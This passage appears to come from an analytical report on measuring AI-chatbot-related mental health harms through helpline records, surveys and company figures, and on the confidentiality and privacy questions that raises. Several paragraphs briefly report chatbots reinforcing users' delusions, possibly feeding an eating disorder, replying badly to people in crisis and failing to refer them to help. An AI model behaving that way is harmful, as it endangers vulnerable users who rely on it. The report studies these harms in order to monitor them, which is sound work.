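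Among chatbot users, 22% of the elevated-risk group used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. Depending on the item, 13% to 31% of those at elevated risk agreed with statements describing delusion-like thoughts about AI or uses of AI that might feed a delusion. Studies of patients' notes and chat logs usually lack such a comparison group. But a single survey can't show whether heavy use made people worse or people who were already struggling used chatbots more.

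### What OpenAI's percentages mean

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who showed signs of distress in a given week. The Windows Central article *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* converted some of these percentages into numbers of people, using the company's figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
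|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together, because one person may appear in all three. Windows Central describes the 560,000 as turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many users did that. Someone in a manic phase, for example, might be asking for help with a business plan.

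The figures measure the state of users, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Only the attachment row concerns the product itself. People with psychosis use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else, and many were ill before they started using ChatGPT. With 800 million users, a large number would show such signs every week even if ChatGPT had never made anyone worse.

OpenAI also acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives in its detection system. When a condition is rare, these can outnumber the true cases. Suppose 200 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 90% of them, or 180. If it also wrongly flags just 0.05% of everybody else, that adds about 500 people. The system would then flag about 680 users, or 0.07%, nearly three quarters of them wrongly. OpenAI doesn't give its error rates, so the true share could be well below 0.07%.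 It could also be higher, because some people never mention their delusions to ChatGPT.

To estimate ChatGPT's own contribution, an outsider would need to know how often it replied badly to these users. OpenAI reports that an update cut such replies by 65% in real conversations about severe mental health symptoms, but doesn't give the starting rate. A 65% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad reply.

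Companies also choose different units. According to Bodner and colleagues, Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude involved emotional or personal support. If every user had 50 conversations and one was about heartbreak, that would be 2% of conversations but 100% of users. This helps explain why company figures can look very small beside those from polls.

OpenAI warns that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable. This is a serious drawback for surveillance, because measuring a trend requires a constant definition. The company could largely solve the problem by running each new detection system on a sample of old conversations as well as new ones, and publishing both results.

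### Incidents taken from the news

The OECD runs an online monitor that groups news articles into AI incidents and uses AI to summarise them. In August 2025 it added an entry called *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises*, which relies mainly on press reports about Keith Sakata, the San Francisco psychiatrist who had admitted a dozen patients. The "wave" therefore came largely from one doctor's caseload, and adding the entry to his hospital's figures would count the same people twice.

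Other databases accept reports directly. According to Reiter, the public AI Incident Database is much larger than the Human Line Project's collection but less carefully edited. Reiter also points out that most people have heard of neither and so won't report to them. The Human Line Project had gathered almost 450 stories when Tech Policy Press published *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*. Its founder wanted evidence that would compel regulation, which is a good reason to collect cases but is unlikely to produce a typical sample.

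News coverage concentrates on deaths. Chung and colleagues reviewed 71 articles and coded an outcome for 61, of which 35 described a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital admission. Where the person's age and the severity were known, 19 of 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. The review's abstract refers to the 35 suicides as "cases", but these figures count articles, because the 71 articles covered only 36 cases in all.

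Lawsuits probably explain part of this pattern. Of the 45 articles with an entry for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit gives reporters a named company and often a chat log. The search also contributed, since two of the five supplementary queries paired a chatbot with the word "suicide". Only four articles mentioned an alternative explanation for what had happened.

Clinical records show a different pattern from news reports. In the Danish notes, worsening delusions were nearly twice as common as suicidal thoughts and questions about self-injury. Both sources miss cases. A newspaper is unlikely to report that a woman has stopped taking her medication and lost her job, and a psychiatric service will have no notes on a teenager who died without seeing a psychiatrist. Someone who relied on the news alone would conclude that chatbots mostly endanger suicidal teenagers, and might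 not think to ask a 45-year-old about delusions, such as a belief in secret codes.

### Who noticed the delusions first

Sources on chatbot-related delusions differ by years in when they first had evidence, and enormously in how large they made the problem look.

| Source | Earliest evidence | Apparent size |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes in Tennessee | Before mid-May 2024 | 28 patients in 40 months |
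| OpenAI | March 2025, in emails to executives | 560,000 weekly users with possible psychosis or mania |
| Human Line Project | March 2025 | Almost 450 stories |
| News media | By May 2025 | A few individual stories |
| Buck and Maheux | July 2025 | 13% to 31% of young chatbot users at elevated risk |
| OECD | August 2025 | One incident, with 12 hospital admissions |
| Mental Health UK | October 2025 | 11% of those using chatbots for mental health |
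| Mind | 2026 | Nearly 10% of safeguarding concerns, for AI harms of all kinds |

The date for the news media comes from Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), whose writers searched academic databases and journalism up to July 2025. They knew of no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. The earliest article in their references about delusional ChatGPT users appeared on 5 May 2025, but there may have been earlier ones.

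Clinicians were the first to record cases. Four of the 28 Tennessee cases were in the notes before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, about a year before the news stories. But Bergson and colleagues identified these cases in hindsight, and the staff who wrote the notes may not have thought the chatbot was important. The study was published in 2026, when the problem was already well known. Østergaard's 2023 suggestion was even earlier, but it was a prediction rather than a case.

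Users, relatives and journalists seem to have been the first to raise the alarm publicly, in spring 2025. Mind recorded its first AI-related safeguarding concern at least seven months later. Helplines and charities may have older cases in their notes that nobody has looked for, but on the published record they were not early to notice this harm. They did much better with fake nudes of children, which British services were warning about by the winter of 2023–24.

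The publicity influenced later sources. The OECD's entry came from the press, and Hannah Okechukwu told Dolan that news reports of young people coming to harm had motivated the study of English students. Surveys are good at measuring a problem once somebody has thought to ask about it, and OpenAI's detection system likewise looks for signs that its staff have defined in advance.

Monthly counts probably wouldn't have raised the alarm in Tennessee, because four cases in about 17 months are too few to cross any sensible threshold. But someone who read all four notes together might have found them odd enough to call another hospital.

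## What distorts the counts

The number of contacts that mention AI can change a lot while the amount of harm stays the same. One fairly recent reason is that chatbots tell people to ring helplines.

### Callers sent by chatbots

At Insafe's March 2026 meeting, helplines in seven of 19 countries reported that AI tools were sending people to them, according to Better Internet for Kids. The British helpline said this was particularly common among victims of sextortion. The Norwegian helpline also suspected that AI tools were sending people its way, because visits to its website had jumped without a matching rise in contacts.

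Some of these callers may also have been harmed by the chatbot that referred them. One person told the German helpline that they had been checking their eating with ChatGPT, which told them after three days to contact the helpline. ChatGPT may have responded sensibly, or it may have reinforced an eating disorder for three days before referring them. A record that notes only that AI was involved would not distinguish between the two.

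Suppose a helpline receives 1,000 contacts a month, and AI plays a part in the problem in 20 of them. Chatbots then start referring another 100 people a month, none of whom have been harmed by AI. The effect on the count of AI-related cases depends on how the helpline records these referrals.

| How the helpline counts | AI contacts | All contacts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the referrals | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
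| Every mention of AI counts | 120 | 1,100 | 10.9% |
| Referrals don't count as AI cases | 20 | 1,100 | 1.8% |
| Referred callers left out altogether | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

A keyword search of the notes would give the 10.9%, a fivefold rise with no new harm. Using the case definition prevents that rise, but the share then falls slightly because the total still includes the referred callers. The share stays steady only if they are left out of both the case count and the total.

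Chatbot referrals can also raise the number of genuine cases a helpline records. Everyone a chatbot refers has used a chatbot, so some will have been harmed by one. If five of the 100 referred callers had been harmed, the count would rise from 20 to 25, even though the same five might have been harmed in the same way a year earlier and not called anyone. A helpline that records referrals separately can therefore publish its count of AI cases with and without referred callers.

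Casey reports that the distressed young people whom chatbots refer to spunout take longer to calm down, and that its volunteers call the emergency services when they can't calm them. This could be a sign that chatbots make people worse, or it could reflect whom they refer. Chatbots are supposed to give out crisis numbers when a user seems to be in crisis, so the people they refer would be more distressed than the average texter even if every conversation had helped.

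The counts were also rising before the report. The service held 52,748 conversations in 2025, 9.4% more than in 2024, and emergency call-outs also increased, according to the Irish Examiner's *Text helpline sees record number of struggling people make contact* (2026). Chatbots may already have been referring some of those texters. Comparing referred texters with others in the same month, on the same measure of distress, would be more informative than comparing one year with the next.

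In the Netherlands, callers referred by chatbots may be less distressed than other callers. Mark Hoogendoorn, an AI researcher at VU Amsterdam, told the university's newspaper that GPT-4 recommended the Dutch suicide line, 113, too rarely and that GPT-5 recommends it far too often, so many more people who aren't thinking about suicide now call it (Ad Valvas, *The dangerous convenience of a therapist in your pocket*, 2026). He doesn't speak for 113 and gave no figures, so this is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

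The Irish and Dutch accounts are compatible if chatbots differ in how readily they give out a helpline number. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. If a company lowers its chatbot's threshold for referring users, it will send helplines more people, who will on average be calmer. A helpline that didn't know about the change might conclude that chatbot users were getting better.

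Chatbot referrals can also move callers between services. OpenAI directs Americans to a single national number, 988, and drafted its crisis-line information with ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of helplines. In Italy, some people referred by ChatGPT contact the foundation behind the helpline instead of the helpline itself. If a chatbot started recommending a different service, one helpline's count would fall and another's would rise.

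### Messages written by chatbots

Insafe reports that people often use AI to write the messages they send to European helplines by email, online form or chat. This affects less than half of contacts, because 52% came by phone in the last quarter of 2025.

Danish counsellors normally use cues in a young person's messages to guess their age and gender, and to judge whether they will understand the reply. They told the March meeting that AI-written messages make this increasingly difficult. With AI, a frightened eleven-year-old can send almost the same polished paragraph as a calm seventeen-year-old.

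Errors in callers' ages would distort the counts as well as the counselling. In a study of about 1,000 pairs of parents and children, the German health insurer DAK-Gesundheit (2026) found that more than half of young people aged 15 and over used applications such as ChatGPT at least once a week. A helpline whose callers are getting older should therefore expect to hear more about AI. Analysts would normally check for this by comparing callers of the same age, but they can't do so if counsellors had to guess ages from text written by a chatbot.

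AI-written messages may also make new harms harder to find. Searches for harms that have no category depend on unusual details, such as a girl's fear that her chatbot is in pain. A chatbot asked to tidy up her message might change that to "anxiety about my online relationships". The simplest remedy is for the counsellor to ask the person's age and then ask them to describe what happened in their own words. The counsellor can also record a suspicion that a message is AI-written, but not as a fact, because people also write stiffly to strangers without using AI.

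### Who calls and who never does

Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages, and her mother learned about them only months after Sophie's death, according to NPR.

Many people may confide only in a chatbot, and most of them will come to no harm. RAND researchers estimated that 8.2 million young Americans had asked a chatbot for emotional advice, according to The Washington Times (2026). In the survey behind that estimate, 63% of such users had told nobody, which would be about 5 million people.

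Underreporting would distort trends less if it stayed constant than if it grew. Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people one year and 2,000 the next, while the share who tell a helpline falls from 10% to 5% because more of them talk to the chatbot instead. The helpline would hear from 100 people in both years. Population surveys can show whether people are confiding less in others, though they can't include people who have died.

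The people who do call helplines are more likely than others to use chatbots, whether or not chatbots harm them. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* that, in the survey of English students, AI use for mental health support was markedly higher among vulnerable and marginalised young people.

Helplines hear mainly from people in distress, which can make a harmless product look dangerous. For example, if one teenager in ten were distressed, and 30% of distressed teenagers and 10% of the others asked chatbots for support, 12% of all teenagers would use chatbots this way. A helpline that heard only from the distressed teenagers would find that 30% of its callers used chatbots for support, two and a half times the general rate, even if no chatbot had ever upset anyone.

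A fairer comparison is with people who are about equally distressed. A helpline could compare people who call about delusions with people who call about debt, or a survey could compare chatbot users and non-users with similar symptoms. This would remove some of the difference between the groups, but it would still be uncertain whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first.

Language also affects who helplines hear from. Samaritans (2026) lists language, cost, stigma and cultural barriers among the obstacles that chatbots remove. Someone who speaks little English may therefore rely on a chatbot because no local helpline offers their language. If the chatbot harms them, an English-language helpline is unlikely to learn of it.

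Chatbots may partly offset this by helping people write to services they couldn't have approached before. That would benefit them but also add a new group to the count. Helplines could record the language of each contact and whether the person used an interpreter or, apparently, a translation tool. A network also needs some members that work in minority languages, because statistical adjustment cannot replace data from callers who never got through.

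### Staff who start to ask, and callers who read the news

If AI plays a part in the problems of 60 callers in every 1,000 but only 20 of them mention it, training staff to ask everyone could triple the count even if the number of affected callers stayed the same. The field for how AI came up helps, but only if counsellors leave the question until near the end of the call. If they ask in the first minute, they can't tell who would have mentioned AI unprompted.

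Training rarely reaches all staff at once, so a supervisor can often compare the counts of trained staff with those of untrained colleagues on similar shifts. A rise only among trained staff suggests greater awareness, while a rise in both groups needs another explanation.

Lawsuits and news stories can affect callers in much the same way. A mother reads that a family is suing a chatbot company, looks through her son's phone and rings a charity. The count goes up, although her son may have been in trouble for months. This is stimulated reporting, as happened with the generic antidepressant in New Zealand. One case can cause several waves of calls if newspapers keep returning to it.

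The date a problem began can help separate old harm from new. If calls rise after a news story and most of the extra callers describe trouble that started long before it, the publicity has probably uncovered existing cases. If many describe trouble that started after a recent update, the update is a more likely cause. People revise their memories once they have read an explanation, so the dates are only a guide.

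Discarding calls that follow publicity would be a mistake. Cases like that of the man who recognised himself in Allan Brooks's story are good evidence that the harm exists, though poor evidence that it is increasing. Analysts could record the dates of news stories, lawsuits and staff training, and mark them on every graph of the count.

### Changes in what counts

Helplines differ in what they call a contact. Nummer gegen Kummer (2026), the German association that runs national helplines for children and parents, registers every call its children's line answers but keeps detailed statistics only on counselling conversations. It sorts the other calls into broad groups. A boy who says a chatbot has scared him and then hangs up might not appear in the detailed figures.

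Total contacts and substantive counselling conversations can move in opposite directions. According to a February 2026 factsheet from Austria's public health institute (Gesundheit Österreich, 2026), the children's helpline Rat auf Draht had fewer contacts but more substantive counselling conversations. If the number of AI cases had stayed constant, they would have made up a larger share of contacts but a smaller share of counselling conversations.

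SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025* reported an 11% rise in the helpline's headline total. Most of that total is sessions with its website chatbot. Referrals probably inflate website visits more easily than other parts of a service, as the Norwegian helpline suspected, so phone calls and emails are a better basis for a trend.

A change in how people contact a helpline can also raise its count of AI cases. Online counselling at Nummer gegen Kummer grew by 38% in 2025. If a helpline has 500 online contacts, of which 4% involve AI, and 500 phone calls, of which 1% do, it counts 25 AI cases. If online contacts then grow by 38% and nothing else changes, the count rises to about 33. The overall share rises only from 2.5% to 2.7%, and the share within each channel stays the same. Publishing figures for each channel separately would prevent a false alarm.

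New categories cause sharper breaks in the counts. When a helpline adds a category for AI, its count starts at zero, and staff file cases there that they would previously have filed under cyberbullying, extortion or excessive use. Staff can measure the break by filing every case under both the old and new schemes for three months, or by applying the new category to a sample of old notes.

Repeat callers inflate counts of contacts. Only 45.3% of the adults who used the German parents' line in 2025 were contacting it for the first time, according to Nummer gegen Kummer. Chatbots could make this worse, because one that recommends a helpline each time a user is distressed may send the same person repeatedly. If 20 people make 20 contacts in January and 22 people make 40 in February, contacts double while the number of people rises by 10%.

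An anonymous helpline can still ask whether the person has been in touch about this before, and publish the number of first contacts separately. It should keep the repeat contacts too, because someone who rings more and more often about the same chatbot may be getting worse.

### Charities' interests

Many of the organisations that publish these counts also want governments to regulate AI. Mind announced the rise in its AI-related safeguarding concerns and called for much stronger regulation in the same release. When the NSPCC published a 36% rise in Childline sessions about online sexual abuse, it again demanded that the government hold technology companies to account. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether either charity would have publicised a fall as prominently.

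Charities might also see chatbots as rivals. Spunout tells young people that a chatbot isn't the best support in a crisis and directs them to its own text service. The advice is sensible, but an organisation protecting its role would say the same. However, there is little sign that chatbots are drawing users away from these services. Conversations at spunout grew in 2025, as did counselling on all the German association's lines, and chatbots are sending people to helplines.

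Other interests may discourage charities from reporting harms. Samaritans campaigns to bring all chatbots under Britain's Online Safety Act, but it has also advised a range of platforms on their chatbots and AI tools. It doesn't say in its briefing whether the platforms pay. The Social Science Research Council discusses partnerships between technology companies and American crisis charities, including the Trevor Project, RAINN and Crisis Text Line. A charity that depends on such a partner might hesitate to publish a number that embarrasses the company. But advising a company can also help a charity understand the company's product and give it someone to ring when the product goes wrong.

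Campaigning charities do publish findings that weaken their case. When Mental Health UK called for urgent safeguards, it also reported that most people who had used chatbots found them beneficial and that 21% had received useful information about managing suicidal thoughts, including referrals to helplines. Samaritans acknowledges that chatbots can calm people down and may be better than nothing at night.

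Openness about method is a better test of a count than the source's motive. Drug companies have far more money at stake than any helpline, yet regulators still use their trials because they can inspect the protocols and data. Nobody can check Hoogendoorn's claim without figures, even though he has no obvious interest in how many people ring 113. Mind does have an obvious interest, but it could remove most of the doubt by publishing the number of concerns, the definition it used and the date when staff began recording mentions of AI.

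A charity's motives can still affect which figures it publishes. Even if it describes its method perfectly, it can release only the one figure in ten that went up. To prevent this, it could commit to publishing the same short table every quarter, whatever the figures are. That would also help it defend itself when a company accuses it of campaigning with statistics.

### What would make the counts more reliable

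The most useful addition would be to ask a random sample of callers one neutral question, such as "Has AI played any part, good or bad, in what we've talked about today?" This is less leading than "Did a chatbot make you feel worse?" and covers fake pictures as well as conversations. Software could choose one contact in ten and prompt the worker to ask towards the end. The worker would then record what part AI played, so that referrals by AI and AI-written messages can be left out of the count.

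A sample needn't be large. A helpline with 5,000 contacts a quarter would ask 500 people. If 30 of them (6%) said AI played a part in the problem, the true share would probably be between about 4% and 8%. That range is too wide to detect a small change, but narrow enough to detect a doubling.

The helpline should go on counting the cases that callers raise themselves, because the two series mean more together than apart.

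| Raised by callers | Answers from the sample | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Flat | Publicity has made callers readier to mention AI |
| Rising | Rising | Wider use, more harm, or more people blaming AI |
| Flat | Rising | A growing problem that callers don't think to mention |

Workers can't put the question to someone who has taken an overdose, so the sample will miss some of the most serious cases. It will miss more of them as chatbots refer more people in crisis to helplines. Workers should mark these contacts "not asked" so that analysts can count them.

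Comparing contacts about AI with contacts about other topics can show whether a rise is specific to AI. Calls to America's 988 line grew by about 87% between July 2022 and September 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. If calls that mention AI had also grown by 87%, their share of all calls wouldn't have changed. Contacts about gambling sites or exam stress could serve as a comparison, since an advertising campaign for the helpline should raise them as well. Social media is a harder comparison because TikTok sends users who report a problem straight to the Greek helpline, which would have to count those referrals separately.

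A network should also calculate its trends from a fixed panel of sites that report in every period, which Insafe's funding gaps make difficult. Even in a fixed panel, the people who reach each site can change. The 988 line routes most calls by the caller's approximate location but routes texts by area code, so a student in California who texts from an Ohio number reaches a centre in Ohio. The agency in charge plans to start routing texts by location by April 2027. Some centres will then gain students and others will lose them, and their AI counts may shift for that reason alone.

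Austria's factsheet is a small example of reading several sources together. One regional crisis line in Upper Austria saw a sharp rise in men seeking counselling about mental health, while demand at the national helplines and mental wellbeing in the population surveys were both fairly stable. Without those other sources, the rise might have suggested a crisis among men. It still needs an explanation, which might be local or might simply be that more men were willing to talk.

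None of these remedies, including random sampling of callers, captures people who never make contact, such as women who don't know that a fake picture of them exists. Publicity can also change people's answers. A man who has read about chatbots and delusions may sincerely blame his chatbot for an illness that began before he used it, while another man who is still deluded may sincerely say that his chatbot is the only thing that has helped.

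## Confidentiality and data sharing

Because helplines promise confidentiality, people tell them things they have told nobody else, but an early-warning system needs some of that information. If callers stopped talking because they learned that their conversations were added to a database, the helpline would lose both the data and the chance to help them.

### Whether sharing puts callers off

Fear of being reported stops some people from seeking help. Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, analysed a survey of 2,462 adults who were waiting to chat with the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. More than a third had at some time not asked someone for help for fear that the person would have to report what they said to an authority. In slides on the same survey, NRCDV (2021), an American domestic violence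 resource centre, gave the share among under-18s as 48%. Everyone surveyed had contacted the hotline, so the results leave out anyone whom this fear had kept from contacting it.

The fear had stopped 18 of the 32 transgender and gender non-conforming people who answered (56%), but only 22% of men. If data sharing deterred callers in a similar way, the helpline's counts would fall most among people who already have reason to distrust the authorities.

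These laws require someone to report a named person, which is far more drastic than adding one to a monthly count. But callers may not know the difference. In *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, a volunteer described a widespread fear that a text service will ring the police, an ambulance or the texter's school. Another guessed that about three quarters of texters in high-risk situations break off the conversation when he asks for details such as a surname and postcode, though he warned against treating his guess as data.

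Telling people the limits of confidentiality may also deter them, though perhaps less than not mentioning confidentiality at all. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) reports a trial in which 562 Californian teenagers listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor. When the doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 53% said they would go back, compared with 62% when the doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions and 72% when the promise was unconditional. No helpline can honestly promise unconditional confidentiality. The difference between 53% and 62% could be due to chance, and the teenagers were judging an imaginary visit.

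A surveillance system that relied on each caller's permission could lose about half its cases, including many of the worst. *Understanding the Profile and Needs of Abused Men* (Hine, Wallace and Bates, 2021) describes a British domestic abuse helpline that asked callers at the end of the call whether it could collect their data. Only 727 of 1,402 agreed, and call handlers didn't ask people who were too distressed.

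None of these studies tested whether people mind being counted anonymously. A text service could test this by randomly showing people one of two truthful notices, only one of which mentions anonymous statistics about AI, and comparing how many leave before describing their problem. If 10% normally leave, the service would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. Spunout's messaging service has nearly 53,000 conversations a year, so it would have enough people in under two months.

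### What the law allows

The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, both derived from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation that uses information about someone's health must follow the ordinary rules and also have a specific justification. These justifications include explicit consent, care, public health, research and statistics. UK law also has a justification for confidential counselling services that cannot reasonably get consent.

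Consent is a poor basis for using data from crisis calls, because it has to be informed and freely given, and someone who is thinking about suicide is in no state to study a privacy policy. The public health ground avoids that problem, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, so a charity can't rely on it merely because it considers its project worthwhile. A network of helplines would therefore have a stronger legal basis if a public health agency with a legal duty to monitor such harms ran the project.

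Data protection law doesn't apply to information that nobody could reasonably link to a person, but removing the name is often not enough. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told Samaritans in a 2014 letter that data without a name can still be personal if an organisation uses it to learn something about an individual. The letter, which a specialist blog published in full (Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015)), applied an older Act, but the principle survives in current law. A national monthly total would normally be anonymous, but a record of a fifteen-year-old in a small town, with the date of her call and the name of her chatbot, might not be.

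Children's data gets extra protection. Online services that rely on consent generally need a parent's permission for children under 13 in the UK, and under an age set between 13 and 16 in each EU country. The GDPR's preamble makes an exception for counselling offered directly to a child, since otherwise a child might need an abusive parent's permission to tell a helpline about the abuse.

Helplines must sometimes break confidence. Childline has a duty to do so when a child is at serious or immediate risk. If someone is at imminent risk and gentler options have failed, counsellors on America's 988 line must arrange an emergency response, with or without that person's consent, according to *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a national survey in which about two in five adults worried that contacting 988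 could lead to police involvement, a forced hospital stay, a bill they couldn't pay, or other people finding out.

A helpline should keep emergency referrals separate from surveillance, because a referral has to identify someone and reach a person who can act that night, while surveillance can wait a week and doesn't need a name. The helpline should explain both to callers in a couple of plain sentences.

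### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line, an American charity, supports people in crisis by text message and keeps records of the conversations, which can reveal changes quickly. In March 2020, according to its chief executive, conversations surged as people struggled with isolation and anxiety, but they involved less suicidal thinking (Trujillo, 2025, *Response From Crisis Text Line*). The charity also let academics study anonymised conversations after a committee of outside experts had assessed their proposals.

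The charity's founder also started a company, Loris.ai, in which the charity kept a significant share. According to *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022), the plan was to teach people outside the charity the skills that its counsellors had learned. Loris went on to sell AI that helps customer service staff judge a customer's mood. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reported that Loris advertised the system as drawing on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages.

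Crisis Text Line removed identifying details from the conversations it shared, and its terms of service permitted the sharing. Every texter received a link to those terms. But danah boyd, a founding member of the charity's board, writes that she knew nobody would read them.

Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and many people were disgusted. Three days later, Crisis Text Line stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete what it had. The charity's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) also announced a plain summary at the top of its terms. Loris had not accessed the data since early 2020, and Trujillo says the charity never gained financially. Boyd, who had voted to create Loris, wrote that with hindsight she would have voted differently.

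People objected to the commercial use of the data; none of these accounts describes anyone identifying a texter from it. The privacy group EPIC (2022) had supported Crisis Text Line's work on sharing scrubbed data with academics, but argued that commercial use crossed an ethical line however thoroughly the charity scrubbed the data. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, suggests that the charity's main mistake was to say it would never share data with companies and then do so. He considers its outside committee a good model, but the charity apparently didn't consult the committee about Loris. Such a committee can protect callers only if it has to approve every use of the data, including commercial ones.

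The scandal doesn't seem to have driven texters away in large numbers. The charity averaged about 800,000 conversations a year before the scandal and more than a million a year afterwards, as its total rose from more than 6.7 million by early 2022 to nearly 10 million by 2024. But the service was already growing before the scandal, so a modest loss of texters could have gone unnoticed. Many people in crisis had also probably never heard of Loris.

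### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans learned in 2014 that people can object to monitoring even when the information is already public. Its app, Samaritans Radar, scanned posts on Twitter (now X) for phrases that suggested someone was struggling. If it found one, it emailed a follower of theirs who had signed up for alerts. It did not tell the people it monitored. A petition called *Shut down Samaritans Radar* put the number of people monitored at more than 900,000 the day after the launch.

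Some users with mental health problems said the Samaritans app would make people censor their posts and make Twitter less safe for those seeking support there. Others pointed out that a bully could sign up for alerts and learn when a victim was at their lowest. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days, later closed it permanently, deleted the data and apologised.

Samaritans had argued that its app raised no privacy issue because the posts were public. The Information Commissioner's Office disagreed, because few people would expect a post to trigger an email from Samaritans about their state of mind. It concluded that the app had probably broken the law, although no complaint indicated that anyone had suffered damage. It also questioned the app's accuracy. Press reports suggested that only 4% of alerts were genuine. The charity had tested the app on many people, but most had some connection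 with the project.

Counting calls to a helpline is less intrusive than this. But researchers who search public posts for new harms from AI could repeat the mistake if they assume they may use anything public. They could avoid most of the trouble by publishing only totals, not contacting the people who wrote the posts, and asking people with mental health problems about the plan before starting.

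### Thirty-seven contacts at Childline

Sharing too little can also harm people. The NSPCC's failure to pass on 37 high-risk contacts over six months became public in June 2026. According to Eichler, the charity did not pass them to the police or councils, but Civil Society's *Regulator in contact with NSPCC over Childline referrals error* (2026) reports that it did not pass them on quickly enough.

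The NSPCC had reported a serious incident to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, the previous October. It involved a young person whose disclosures should have gone to the police straight away. The charity apologised, audited its high-risk contacts and began a programme of new training, closer oversight and £7 million of new technology. The Commission said it was assured that the trustees were taking the matter seriously.

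Neither account gives the cause of the failure, so it would be wrong to blame excessive caution about privacy. They also don't give the total number of high-risk contacts, which is needed to calculate how often referrals failed. But the charity could have noticed the problem by comparing the number of contacts that counsellors marked as high-risk each month with the number of referrals it made. The gap would have averaged about six a month, and someone could have looked into each missing referral.

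An anonymous statistic about AI would not have protected any of these children. If a chatbot is coaching a girl to starve herself, the counsellor may need to arrange help that night.

### How much detail to share

A helpline can share anything from a single number to the counsellor's notes. Depending on what it shares, the network would get quite a different picture of the invented girl who was too frightened to sleep while her chatbot was "alone".

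| What the helpline shares | What the network learns about her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One total | One more contact involved AI | Hides what happened |
| A table with small numbers hidden | "Fewer than five" teenagers were frightened by a companion app | Hides new harms |
| A few coded fields for each case | The app's name, "conversation partner", "losing sleep" | An unusual combination may identify her |
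| Answers to searches of its own notes | Two notes mention a chatbot that suffers | Repeated searches may single her out |
| Redacted notes | Most of what the counsellor wrote | Her story may identify her |

Totals reveal the least about callers. The NSPCC can publish how many Childline sessions mentioned TikTok, for example, without revealing anything about a particular child. But a total for sessions that mentioned AI would count frightened chatbot users together with victims of fake nudes.

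A table gives more detail, and hiding small numbers in it protects the people counted. The Danish team did this for very small groups of patients. But if 27 helplines each heard from two people about the same new harm, and each hid any number below five before sharing its table, the network would receive 27 blanks instead of a total of 54. It would be better for one trusted body to add up the real numbers and hide small totals only on publication. That body would also have to check that readers can't work out a hidden number by subtraction. If a table gives a total of 60 and the visible entries add up to 57, the one hidden entry must be three.

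Coded fields, such as the five in the short record for AI cases, let the network look for combinations that nobody thought to count, but an unusual combination can also identify someone. If the fields had 20, 4, 5, 10 and 3 possible answers, there would be 12,000 combinations. If each were equally likely, about 96% of the records in a file of 500 cases would be unique. Real cases cluster, so fewer would be unique. A unique record identifies someone only to a person who already knows part of the story, but that person could be a parent or an abusive partner.

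Helplines can also keep their records in-house and let the analyst send them questions. Each charity searches its own notes for, say, "chatbot" near "pain" or "suffer", and returns only the number of matches. This would suit harms that have no category yet. However, someone could ask for the number of matches in one town, then for the number excluding fifteen-year-olds, and the difference might be one girl, who could then be identified. Charities should therefore approve each question, keep a log and refuse pairs of questions that could single someone out.

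Redacted notes are the most useful data for an analyst but also the hardest to make safe. For the research in *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, the charity behind Shout, a British text line, removed names, phone numbers and addresses by comparing the text with a word list. Trained researchers could then read the text only on a secure server. A word list can miss an identifying phrase such as "the only girl in the boys' team", and it might also delete the name of a companion chatbot called Lily. Boyd acknowledges that people might be identifiable even after Crisis Text Line scrubbed its data, which is why the charity also limited researchers' access and used contracts to ban them from trying to identify anyone.

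### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit what a published figure can reveal about one person. Someone adds a random number to the true count before publishing it. The method satisfies the definition if, for any set of possible results S,

P(result in S with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without her record)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With ε = 1, any result is at most 2.7 times as likely with her record as without it. If her father thought there was a 10% chance that she had contacted the helpline about a chatbot, the published figure could raise his estimate to 23% at most.

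For a count in which each person appears once, it is enough to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 1.4 when ε = 1. If 27 helplines each add their own noise before sending in their figures, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √27 × 1.4, or about 7.3.

| | Noise added once, to the total | Noise added by each of 27 helplines |
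|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| Chance that a true total of 0 appears as 3 or more | 2.5% | 34% |

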